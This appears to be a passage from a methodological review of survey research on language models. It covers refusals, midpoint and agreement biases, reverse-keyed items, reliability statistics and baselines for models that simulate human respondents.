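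A model may also give a middle answer in place of a refusal, particularly if the instructions demand a number. Refusals are weak evidence of a model's position because they vary with how the question is presented. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemini refused to answer 98% of questions about Swiss popular votes in a brief German version, but only 13% with full context. If each refusal had been counted as a middle answer, Gemini would have looked like an almost perfect centrist in the brief version and a model with opinions on most issues in the full one, even though only the amount of background in the prompt differed.

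*Think Again!* (2025) distinguishes refusals from neutral answers by giving refusals their own axis. Strong answers score −1 or 1, weak ones −0.5 or 0.5, and neutral ones 0, all on one line. A refusal is placed 0.5 to the side of the neutral point, at the same distance from agreement and disagreement. A switch from "neutral" to a refusal therefore counts as a change when the researchers measure how much a model's answers vary between repetitions.

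Wachter and colleagues instead modelled avoidance first and then the political direction of the remaining answers. They asked language models for open-ended reactions to 105 political statements, and another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 93% of the statements and the small Llama 3.2-1B avoided 55%, while versions the researchers had trained on partisan material avoided at most 13%. They concluded that standard models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed.

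The conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The sorting had no middle category, so a reply that weighed both sides evenly probably counted as avoidance, like an outright refusal. A model that often avoids questions can also be one-sided in the answers it does give. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "skip" or "prefer not to answer" option to tests of social bias. Models used the option, but it rarely changed their measured preferences by more than five percentage points, and a model's abstention rate was a poor predictor of its bias.

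Uncertainty is easier to recognize if the answer probabilities are available. If one model gives the middle option, 3, a 95% probability and another splits 30–40–30 between 2, 3 and 4, 3 is the most likely answer from both. The second model is undecided between mild agreement and mild disagreement. The first may hold a neutral position or have a habit of choosing the middle option, and the probabilities don't show which.

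There is good evidence that language models have response habits that don't depend on content. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to pick a number, a task with no content. With five numbers to choose from, instruction-tuned models picked 3 most often in 30 of 33 conditions, and base models did so in 13 of 16. The models also avoided the lowest and highest numbers. On a five-point questionnaire, the same tendencies would produce many midpoints and few end points, regardless of what the items were about. The preference for the middle seems weaker in longer ranges. Between 1 and 100, instruction-tuned models ranked the number next to the midpoint slightly below a typical alternative.

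A researcher can test whether a model chooses the midpoint out of habit by adding statements with obvious answers, such as "Ice is colder than steam". A model that chooses the midpoint for these is not expressing neutrality. If midpoint answers are disguised refusals, they should instead cluster on sensitive subjects. Renumbering a 1-to-5 scale from 0 to 4 would show whether the model favors the middle position or the number 3.

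### An always-midpoint respondent in the European Social Survey

Middle answers can also distort comparisons of whose values a model shares. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 29 European countries and Israel, with questions on topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. The researchers put each question to each model 20 times, in English and without a persona, and used the model's most common answer. They left out eight questions that at least one model never answered.

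For each question, they calculated the agreement between a person and a model as

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

On a five-point scale, a gap of one point gives a score of 0.8 and a gap of two gives 0.6. The largest possible gap, four points, gives 0.2, so the score never reaches zero. The scores were averaged over all questions for each person, then over the people in each group.

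The models' answers agreed more with those of people who were better educated, richer and less religious. People who found it hardest to live on their household income scored 0.039 below those who found it easiest. Muslims scored 0.035 below the overall average, the lowest of any social group. The widest gap was between countries, with Sweden 0.090 above Bulgaria. Weighting the countries to have similar social compositions hardly reduced these differences. Country alone explained between 7% (Mistral Large) and 28% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores.

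These patterns might have come from how people use the scale. Take a five-point question and four kinds of respondent that a person's answer could be compared with:

| Compared with | Person answers 3 | Person answers 4 | Person answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Uniformly random | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Always 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Always 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

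The midpoint respondent agrees most with moderate people because their answers are closest to the middle. For example, one group might split evenly between 2 and 4, and another between 1 and 5. Both groups average 3, but the midpoint respondent scores 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. It would seem to share the first group's values, although it has none. The table also shows that random answers score higher with moderate people, so a score that falls as people's answers become more extreme does not prove that a model chooses the middle.

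Wightman and colleagues built a control respondent that always gives the exact center of the scale and calculated its agreement with every social group. Since it takes no position, any difference in agreement between groups must come from how extreme their answers are. The groups did differ in extremeness, but not in a pattern that could account for the main results. The researchers concluded that extremeness may contribute to some groups' scores.

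They also measured each person's extremeness, as the average distance of their answers from the midpoint, and plotted it against agreement with each model. For two models, agreement was clearly lower among people who gave more extreme answers. The appendix names these models as Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, but the main text says the models that tend to answer at the midpoint are Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, so it is unclear which Claude model is meant. Whichever pair is correct, group differences for those two models deserve more suspicion than for the others.

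Refusals do not explain the middling answers in any simple way. Of the ten models, Mistral Large refused least often (0.8% of requests) and Claude Opus 4.7 most often (20.8%). Mistral Large may have given middle answers instead of refusing, but Claude Opus 4.7, if it does favor middle answers, gave them and also refused often.

The control casts more doubt on the overall scores than on the group differences. If people's answers were spread evenly over the options, a midpoint respondent would score about 0.75, slightly above the 0.745 of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the ten models. Even if people chose only end points, it would score between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the length of the scale. Six of the models scored between 0.58 and 0.61 with real people. The three highest-scoring models are the three that the paper names as middling in one place or the other. A model may therefore score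 high on this measure by avoiding positions. Wightman and colleagues also put little weight on the overall scores, but their reason is that these changed when they resampled the models' answers, while the group differences remained stable.

A stricter test of the group differences would add each person's extremeness to the regression that predicts agreement. This would show how much of the gap between, say, Sweden and Bulgaria remains among people whose answers are equally extreme. A second control respondent could give the average European answer to every question. It would agree more with some countries than with others merely because their people are closer to the average. Comparing people with the midpoint respondent would not detect this effect on questions where most Europeans take the same side.

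## Testing whether models differ in traits or only in response style

Studies that profile language models usually claim that models differ, for instance that one is more neurotic than another or more willing to gamble. Researchers can use reverse-keyed items to estimate trait and agreement bias for each model. A single correlation can show which of the two is responsible for the differences across a whole panel of models, which a list of these estimates does not yet show.

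### The sign of one correlation

In the additive model, a respondent averages F = θ + b on the forward-keyed items and R = 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones, before recoding. If respondents differ only in the trait θ, those with a higher F have a lower R, and the correlation between F and R across respondents is −1. If they differ only in agreement bias b, both averages rise together and the correlation is +1. When they differ in both, multiplying out the two expressions gives

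Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

The terms that contain both θ and b cancel. The covariance, and so the correlation ρ, is therefore positive when respondents differ more in bias than in trait, and negative when they differ more in trait. If trait and bias are unrelated and there is little noise, F and R both have the variance Var(θ) + Var(b), so

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ))/(Var(b) + Var(θ)).

Rearranging gives the bias share, which is the part of the differences between respondents that comes from agreement bias:

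Var(b)/(Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2.

Take four models that differ little in the trait and a lot in the bias:

| Model | Trait θ | Bias b | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| B | 2.8 | +0.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.2 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| D | 3.2 | +0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The trait has a variance of 0.04 and the bias a variance of 0.36, so F and R each have a variance of 0.40, and their covariance is 0.32. This makes ρ 0.8 and the bias share 90%. The researcher has to use the raw answers to the reverse-keyed items, because recoding them flips the sign of the correlation.

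Noise in the items pulls ρ toward zero and the estimated bias share toward one half. Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of one point around their expected values and each average uses only five items. Noise then adds 0.2 to the variance of both F and R, which lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.53 and the estimated bias share from 90% to 77%. A correlation between trait and bias instead pushes ρ away from zero. Neither effect changes the sign of ρ, so the sign is more trustworthy than the exact share.

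### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues derived this test and applied it to the 300-item personality inventory, which has 60 items for each of the Big Five traits. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so both averages rest on at least 24 items and noise matters little. The open models in the panel had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and each item went into a fresh conversation. These are the correlations between F and R:

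| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

For every trait, the correlation has opposite signs in people and models. People who agree that they worry tend to reject the statement that they keep their cool, while models that agree with the first statement tend to agree with the second also. Applying the formula to these correlations gives the bias shares reported at the start, 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

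The last column leaves out the five models that gave one number to all 300 items, and the bias share is still about 78–87%. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few models. For agreeableness among the 51 models, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.32 to 0.72, which corresponds to a bias share between 66% and 86%. Even 66% is far above any bias share in the human data.

The correlations were also positive but weaker for the ten proprietary models. Meyer and colleagues treat these correlations as descriptive because ten respondents are too few for a separate test. The typical size of these models' bias was about the same as the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm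 of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not significant for any trait.

Sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to agree with users, doesn't easily explain the bias in this panel, because it should push every model toward agreement and the bias went in both directions. Within a model, the bias was stable across questionnaires of the same type but less stable between self-descriptions and choice tasks. The stability suggests that the bias isn't pure noise, but the variation means that a model doesn't have one fixed value of b across instruments.

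### How a habit makes a questionnaire look reliable

Researchers often defend a score by showing that the items of a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) writes in two ways. One compares the variances of the items with the variance of their total. The other needs only the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of items, after recoding:

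α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The two agree when all items have the same variance. Researchers commonly accept a scale with an alpha above 0.7.

A response style can produce a high alpha on its own. Suppose each respondent gives the same number to all ten items of a scale, and respondents differ only in which number they give. With no reverse-keyed items, every pair of items correlates perfectly and alpha is 1. If three items are reverse-keyed, recoding makes each of those three correlate at −1 with each of the other seven. Of the 45 pairs, 24 now correlate at +1 and 21 at −1. The average correlation is 3/45, or about 0.067, and alpha is 0.67/1.6, or about 0.42.

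| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −1.67 |
| 5 | −0.11 | none |

On the balanced scale, every respondent has the same total, so alpha has no finite value. Many questionnaires have only one or two reverse-keyed items. With so few, respondents who never read the questions still produce an alpha that most journals would accept.

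Real respondents also have traits and make errors. For a long scale with a share p of reverse-keyed items, the additive model gives an average correlation of roughly

r = (Var(θ) + (1 − 2p)²·Var(b))/(Var(θ) + Var(b) + noise variance).

The trait contributes the same amount regardless of the keying, but the bias's contribution shrinks to 16% of its full size at p = 0.3 and to zero at p = 0.5. If consistency collapses as the keying approaches balance, that consistency came from the bias.

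Meyer and colleagues looked for this collapse in 29 instruments. Five were the personality traits, and the other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk that Frey and colleagues had given to 1,507 people. The more reverse-keyed items an instrument had, as a share of its total, the lower the average correlation between items in the models' answers. This relation was −0.95 across the 29 instruments for models and much weaker, at −0.41, for people. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Items correlated less strongly in people than in models on instruments keyed in one direction, and more strongly on balanced ones.

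The gradient also persisted when the researchers changed the procedure. They varied whether earlier items stayed in the conversation, whether the model wrote its answer or they read it from the probabilities, and whether the answer options appeared in the usual or reverse order. They also placed real people's earlier answers in the conversation. In all ten conditions the correlation was between −0.83 and −0.95, and small and large models hardly differed. Leaving out reverse-keyed items with a negation changed the personality correlations by at most 0.08. The researchers tested only the open models with these variations and the proprietary ones only in the standard condition, so there is less reason to be confident about the proprietary models.

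There are also two reasons for some caution about the −0.95. Its confidence interval, from −0.98 to −0.90, treats the 29 instruments as independent, but six are parts of one risk questionnaire and several others are also related to each other. In addition, the position of the gamble in one of the choice tasks depends on whether the amounts are gains or losses. A model that avoided risks with gains and sought them with losses, as many people do, would choose the same position throughout and appear to have a position bias, even though it had read every problem. Neither issue is likely to overturn a gradient this steep.

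*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* provides a partly independent check, with mostly larger models, 30 runs per item and a temperature of 1. On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.167. The paper attributes this to agreement bias and from then on uses only the forward-keyed extraversion items, which had an alpha of 0.932. But without the reverse-keyed items, the scale can't show whether that higher alpha reflects extraversion or agreement bias.

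A pure response-style account fits the other traits in that data set less well. The openness scale has two reverse-keyed items out of ten, and its alpha of 0.78 is about what constant respondents would get (0.80). But conscientiousness has four out of nine, which would give constant respondents an alpha of −9, and the models' alpha was 0.72. Neuroticism has three out of eight, and its alpha was 0.80. Some of these models therefore differed in ways that followed item direction. They may differ in a trait or in how strongly they lean toward the desirable answer, which also follows item direction.

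The new instrument that gives the paper its title has the opposite weakness. About half of the original items were reverse-keyed, but statistical selection kept 100 items in five groups, and within each group agreement always moves the score in the same direction. A model that answered 5 to every item would get the highest possible score for guardedness, boldness and verbosity and the lowest for responsiveness and deference. A habit of agreeing can therefore produce alphas like the 0.93 to 0.97 found here. But that habit alone would not sort the items into five groups, so it is unlikely to explain the results fully.

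### Profiles that change with the items

If bias dominates, a researcher can change which model looks more neurotic by changing the items. In the example with four models, B scores 3.4 on the forward-keyed items and C scores 2.6, so B appears to have more of the trait. On the reverse-keyed items, after recoding, B scores 2.2 and C scores 3.8. A balanced scale would give B 2.8 and C 3.2, which puts C ahead by a much smaller difference.

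Meyer and colleagues drew two such profiles for each model, one from forward-keyed items and one from reverse-keyed items, on the 14 instruments that had both. They measured bias as half the gap between the two profiles. Its average size across instruments ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 among the models, with a mean of 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The bias was larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), which the researchers suggest is because training data contain more material about personality tests than about risk instruments. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still had clearly different profiles on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

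The human comparison figure of 0.09 makes people look steadier than they are because it comes from the average of the whole sample, in which one person's tendency to agree cancels another's tendency to disagree. Meyer and colleagues average across people to remove the noise in individual answers, which is reasonable, but this also removes real differences in bias. The human median from the personality data, which several proprietary models matched, is a fairer standard for a single model.

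*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports substantially different profiles for nine models on 20 dimensions, and attributes what the profiles share to alignment training rather than human-like personality. Response style is a more plausible explanation for some of these findings than for others. On a questionnaire about moral values, the models generally gave more weight to fairness and harm than to purity, authority and loyalty. A habit of agreeing cannot explain this order, because all the items are scored in the same direction and the habit would raise every value equally. It could well explain why one model scores higher than another on all five values. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* reports that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires, and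 a shared habit might also contribute to that component.

### When all models have the same trait

The bias share describes the differences between models. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that come from habit, which it is not. Suppose three models all have a conscientiousness of 4.4 and biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.2:

| Model | F | R |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Second | 4.4 | 1.6 |
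| Third | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Each model agrees with statements about being careful and rejects statements about being careless. With enough items, each would pass a shuffle test. But the correlation between F and R is +1 and the bias share is 100%, because the models differ only in a small bias. The same would happen with people selected for identical traits.

This is a realistic concern, because developers train their models toward similar ideals of a helpful assistant. The 25-model study seems to contain an example. All of its models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on deference, which means they averaged at least 4 on 26 statements such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". A habit of agreeing could explain these scores. But GPT-5.4 Nano averaged only 1.81 on the verbosity items, where a high number also means agreement, so at least this model was distinguishing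 between statements.

In the panel of 56 models, however, a shared assistant character is an unlikely explanation, because the trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of 3 on all five traits. If training had given the models a common character, it would presumably be agreeable, conscientious and calm, with scores well away from 3. Constant and random respondents do have trait estimates at or near the midpoint. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, so it seems unlikely that the whole panel just happens to be moderate on every trait.

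Half of the panel has 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so this argument is mainly about small models. The strongest models may be different. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models were no more biased than the median person, yet their forward and reverse averages still did not move in opposite directions. If bias of an ordinary size outweighs the trait differences, those differences must be small. A high bias share among the strongest models may therefore reflect similar traits more than careless answering. Ten models are too few to settle this. Reporting the two variances separately, next to the human ones, would help, because the share alone can't distinguish a large bias from a small spread in the trait.

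Meyer and colleagues point out that social desirability, a preference for good-sounding answers, raises agreeableness and lowers neuroticism, so their decomposition counts it as trait. This holds where models differ in that preference, but a preference that all models shared equally would move the whole cluster away from the midpoint and add nothing to either variance. No such shift appeared, perhaps partly because the models received one item at a time. The drift toward desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues observed grew as items accumulated in one conversation.

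Misreading is another way to get a positive correlation. If respondents have no agreement bias but miss the reversal on a share q of the reverse-keyed items, then

Cov(F, R) = −(1 − 2q)·Var(θ).

When q exceeds one half, the covariance is positive and the test attributes real trait differences to bias. The check with negation-free items does not rule out this error, because models can miss reversals that contain no "not". One could detect the error by comparing the sign of b between models high and low in the trait, as one would between the traits of a single model.

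### One model, one respondent

The human correlations come from 20,993 separate people, but it is less clear what each of the 56 models represents. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues asked whether a language model is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a different person, and they found no agreement in the literature. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one individual because most users encounter its default behavior. A model that answers as a described person may behave differently, and the test would then have to be run across those simulated people.

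When models are treated as individuals, the bias share depends on which models are included. The researchers took nearly every suitable open model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted different sizes from the same family as different respondents. A panel with more very small models would have more constant respondents and a larger bias share, and a panel with many close relatives has fewer independent cases than models. In the 25-model study, the five groups of items stayed mostly intact when any one developer's models were left out, but the verbosity group changed a good deal without OpenAI's four. Repeating the forward-reverse correlation with each developer's models left out in turn would be a useful check on the larger panel.

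At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, which removes sampling noise but hides small differences in probability. Suppose a model is slightly more likely to answer 4 than 3 on forward-keyed items, and 3 than 2 on reverse-keyed ones. Its averages will be 4 and 3, even if its answer probabilities would give 3.5 and 2.5, so its estimated bias will be 0.5 instead of zero. This rounding should partly cancel across many items and models, and the gradient with keying balance remained when the researchers used answer probabilities. They consider a substantial change under random sampling implausible. The extraversion result from 30 runs at temperature 1 supports them. The conscientiousness and neuroticism scales behaved better in the same data, which gives some reason for doubt, although those models were also larger on average.

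The ten proprietary models answered the personality items on April 15, 2026 and the risk tasks on May 27. They were three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Later releases, such as the GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 models in *Probable but Not Valid*, were not included. If the proprietary models are less biased because they are more capable, newer ones may be less biased still, but bias barely changes with size among the open models, which is a reason not to assume this.

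### Differences that a uniform habit cannot produce

A different design looks for individuality in the pattern of answers instead of the total. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how arousing, funny or masculine a word is. Every model rated the words five times at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The researchers then fitted a crossed random-effects model, a regression that splits each rating into parts belonging to the word, to the model and to their combination:

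rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The word term is the part of a word's rating that the models share. (Kriegmair and Wulff call it "trait", but it belongs to the word, not to a language model.) The model term is a constant amount by which one model rates everything higher or lower, much like b. The combination term is the remaining difference when a model repeatedly rates a particular word higher or lower than the first two terms predict. Suppose the models on average give "thunder" a 5 for arousal, and one model rates all words a point higher than the rest. The first two terms predict a 6 for that model. If it gives an 8 every time, the extra 2 points are specific to this model and this word. Repeated ratings make it possible to separate such a difference from noise.

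On average, the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the combination of model and word accounted for 16.9%. The remainder, about half, was constant bias and noise. The share from the combination of model and word ranged from 4.8% for whether a word is positive or negative to 34.0% for its association with men or women.

To find out how large the specific share could be by chance, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 data sets for each property with the same word, model and noise variances but no specific part, and fitted the full regression to them. The specific share stayed below 0.033% in every simulation. The simulated respondents' ratings vary by word and include a constant bias, so exceeding this baseline is stronger evidence of attention to content than exceeding one based on random responses.

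But the regression accounts for only one kind of response style. It allows each model to shift all its ratings by the same amount, not to spread them more widely than other models do. A model that favors the ends of the scale would rate exciting words higher and calm words lower than the rest, and the regression would treat these differences as specific to that model and word. If each model multiplies every word's distance from the average by its own stretch factor g, the spurious variance is Var(g) times the variance between words. To produce the whole 16.9% from a word variance of 32.1%, g would need a standard deviation of about 0.7 across models, which is a lot. With a more modest 0.3, stretching would account for about 3 of the 16.9 percentage points.

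Misread scales could affect some properties more than others. The arousal scale ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm", the reverse of what most people would expect, and arousal had the second-largest specific share, at 22.6%. A model that sometimes took 9 to mean excited would seem to have highly individual ratings for tens of thousands of words. Checking whether any model's ratings run opposite to the consensus would reveal this.

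Another result makes it unlikely that scale use explains all the differences between models. The researchers predicted each model's deviations from the consensus on one property, using either its own deviations on the other 13 properties or another model's. The model's own deviations explained, on average, 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance. If models differed only in how much they stretched or compressed the same consensus answers, their deviations would be proportional to one another, and the ratio would be close to 1.

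The two studies, which Wulff co-wrote, are compatible. In the questionnaire study, a model's unusual reaction to a single item counts as noise, and only a tendency across all 60 items of a scale counts as a trait. Models may therefore differ consistently in how they rate individual words and still barely differ in neuroticism. The 16.9% has no human counterpart in the study because the available human ratings are averages over many people, so it is unclear whether ten people would differ more or less than ten models. Adding a separate slope for each model to the regression would show how much of the 16.9% remains after accounting for differences in how widely models spread their ratings.

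## Baselines for models that simulate human respondents

A language model can also simulate many different respondents. The researcher describes someone, such as a 46-year-old manager in services with a university degree, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Repeating this with a few hundred descriptions produces a simulated sample, which some researchers and companies use to pilot a questionnaire or even to replace a survey. Researchers can check the accuracy of these answers against those of real people who fit the same descriptions and filled in the same questionnaire, which they can't do for a model's answers about itself.

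When a model simulates human respondents, a control that uses no human data is too easy to beat. The useful comparison is with simple generators built from human answers without a language model. If one of these generators does as well as the model, the model's score is not evidence that the model understood the questions or the people.

### Four generators

| Generator | Human data it uses | What a model shows by beating it |
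|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | None | Its answers vary somewhat as people's do |
| Independent draws | How often people chose each answer to each item | Its answers to different items fit together |
| Prediction from demographics | How answers differ between groups | It can tell more about people than their group's usual answer |
| Gaussian copula | Answer frequencies and the correlations between items | It reproduces something further, such as the link between a person's profile and their answers |

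The independent-draws baseline is the earlier control that samples each answer from the human frequencies for that item, so its answers to different items are unrelated. The demographic baseline can be a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among people of the same age, sex and education, or a regression on those three variables.

The Gaussian copula keeps the item frequencies and also makes the answers of each simulated person hang together:

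1. Record how often people chose each answer to each item.
2. Convert the answers to values on a normal distribution according to their rank, and estimate the correlations between items from these values.
3. For each simulated person, draw one normal value per item, with those correlations.
4. Turn each value into a percentile, and give the answer found at that percentile among the human answers to the item.

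Suppose 60% of people answered 3 or lower on an item and 90% answered 4 or lower. A value of 0.5 drawn from a standard normal distribution is at the 69th percentile, so the simulated person answers 4. On a second item that correlates strongly with the first, the same person will usually be at a high percentile too.

This procedure does not use the meaning of the items. It also reproduces correlations regardless of their cause, including those that come from people's own response styles, so a model that matches a copula may still have such styles.

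### The Lithuanian employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built these baselines for their August 2026 study of 263 employees. Each of the 37 models received the profiles of the same 100 employees and answered all 68 items in a single reply. The profiles covered facts such as age, role and sector, and how relevant recent changes at work were to the person. The score compares a simulated sample with all 263 people:

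score = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G

D measures how similar the answer frequencies are, and C measures how similar the correlations between items are. R compares Cronbach's alpha for the scale of attitudes to change. M compares an indirect effect, the extent to which attitudes to change are linked to performance through work engagement. G measures whether groups such as managers and non-managers differ as they do in reality.

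| Source | D | C | R | M | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | 0.395 | 0.000 | – | – | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| Independent draws | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.444 |
| Demographic group averages | 0.989 | 0.169 | 0.336 | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.589 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.520 | 0.814 |
| Copula fitted on other people | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.970 | 0.722 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
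| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.886 |

The copula in the table was fitted on the 163 employees whose profiles the models did not receive. A copula fitted on all 263 scored 0.936, higher than the real answers of the other 100 employees, because its fitting data included the people it was scored against.

The best model, MiniMax M3, and the copula score about the same overall. After weighting, MiniMax M3 scores 0.068 points lower than the copula on answer frequencies and 0.055 higher on the indirect effect. The higher score on the indirect effect can't show that the model is realistic, because real people barely beat random draws on this component. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.707, and independent draws scored 0.667. The score for this component, M, is 1 minus the sample's distance from the human indirect effect of 0.16 divided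 by 0.5, so a sample with no indirect effect still gets 0.68.

The models were given the profiles and the copula was not, which could have given the models an advantage. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore built another version of the copula that first predicted each item from the same profile and then added correlated variation. It reproduced group differences better, but its total score did not improve (0.929 with cross-validation, against 0.936 without the profile). The profiles apparently contain little information about how these people answered.

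They also trained classifiers to tell simulated respondents from real ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median result across the 37 models was 0.99, and even MiniMax M3's respondents were easy to spot (0.98). The classifiers could not tell the copula's respondents from real ones.

### Compressed answers and factor structure

The models' answers may have been distinguishable from people's partly because they were compressed toward the midpoint. A real employee's answers had an average standard deviation of 1.19 points across items, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee's. On average, the models chose end points 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often. Correlations can't be used to detect this compression, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint leaves them unchanged.

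Agreement bias was a smaller problem, averaging 0.24 human standard deviations above the human mean and ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. In the 31 models with repeated runs, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively across the simulated people, at −0.52 on average. The simulated people therefore differed more in attitude than in agreement bias, the opposite of what Meyer and colleagues found across 56 models answering as themselves. The two results are compatible because the profiles give the simulated people a basis for different attitudes.

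The item-permutation test of factor structure, described earlier for work engagement, gave very different results on the four questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Average match with people | Match expected by chance | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
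| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

For all seven models that failed on work performance, the factor analysis produced no usable solution. The models' best match is on work engagement, but their result on work performance is much stronger evidence. The chance level is probably higher where one general factor dominates, because swapping item labels then changes little. In people, such a factor accounts for 45% of the shared variance on the performance questionnaire and 67% on attitudes to change. MiniMax M3, the best model on the composite score, did no better than chance on engagement with change.

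### Predicting one person's answers

A simulated sample can look right overall even if each simulated person answers differently from the real one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined this for the item "I don't like changes" in repeated runs for 30 employees. The models' average answers correlated at only 0.05 with the employees' own. The models gave too much weight to the profile's record of how relevant the employee had said the changes were. Their average answers correlated with it at −0.72, against −0.14 in the full human sample.

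Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested individual predictions on two much larger surveys. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from World Values Survey data covering 63 countries. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama) gave either one answer per person or a probability for each option. The researchers fitted the baselines on half the people and tested them on others. The simplest baseline returned the most common answer to each question. The others were a demographic lookup table, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

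On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time and the regression 62.2%. The best model only tied with the lookup table. On the world values questions, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were 14 to 22 percentage points worse when they gave a single answer. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result. The models were much better at reproducing overall answer frequencies, especially when they gave probabilities, so reporting only those frequencies would have hidden their failure to beat the lookup table.

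Chen and colleagues also found that models exaggerate how much demographics matter. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Compression alone can inflate this percentage. If two equal groups average 2.9 and 3.1 and people within each have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains 1% of the variance. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.1, it explains 50%. But compression doesn't fully explain the result here, because the gaps between groups were also two to four times as large in the models as in people.

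The Lithuanian study found less exaggeration. When the researchers switched a profile between manager and non-manager, the models' answers shifted by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the education level shifted them by 0.33, less than the 0.44 seen in people, and changing the gender shifted them by 0.06. Since models don't exaggerate every group difference, a researcher has to check each one in human standard deviations.

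*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched respondents simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini one to one with 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. The profiles included personal values as well as demographics. With the variance of the human answers set to 1, the variance explained by the profile was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT, but only 0.19 for people.

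In Suchecki and Florès's results, a statistical baseline predicted people's answers clearly better than the models did from the same facts. This baseline, the typical answer for a profile as estimated from the human data, correlated at 0.44 with the matched person's real answers, while the models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer. If they carried no other information about the person, their correlation with the person's answers should be roughly 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, which is close to the observed value.

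### Newer models and a new answer format

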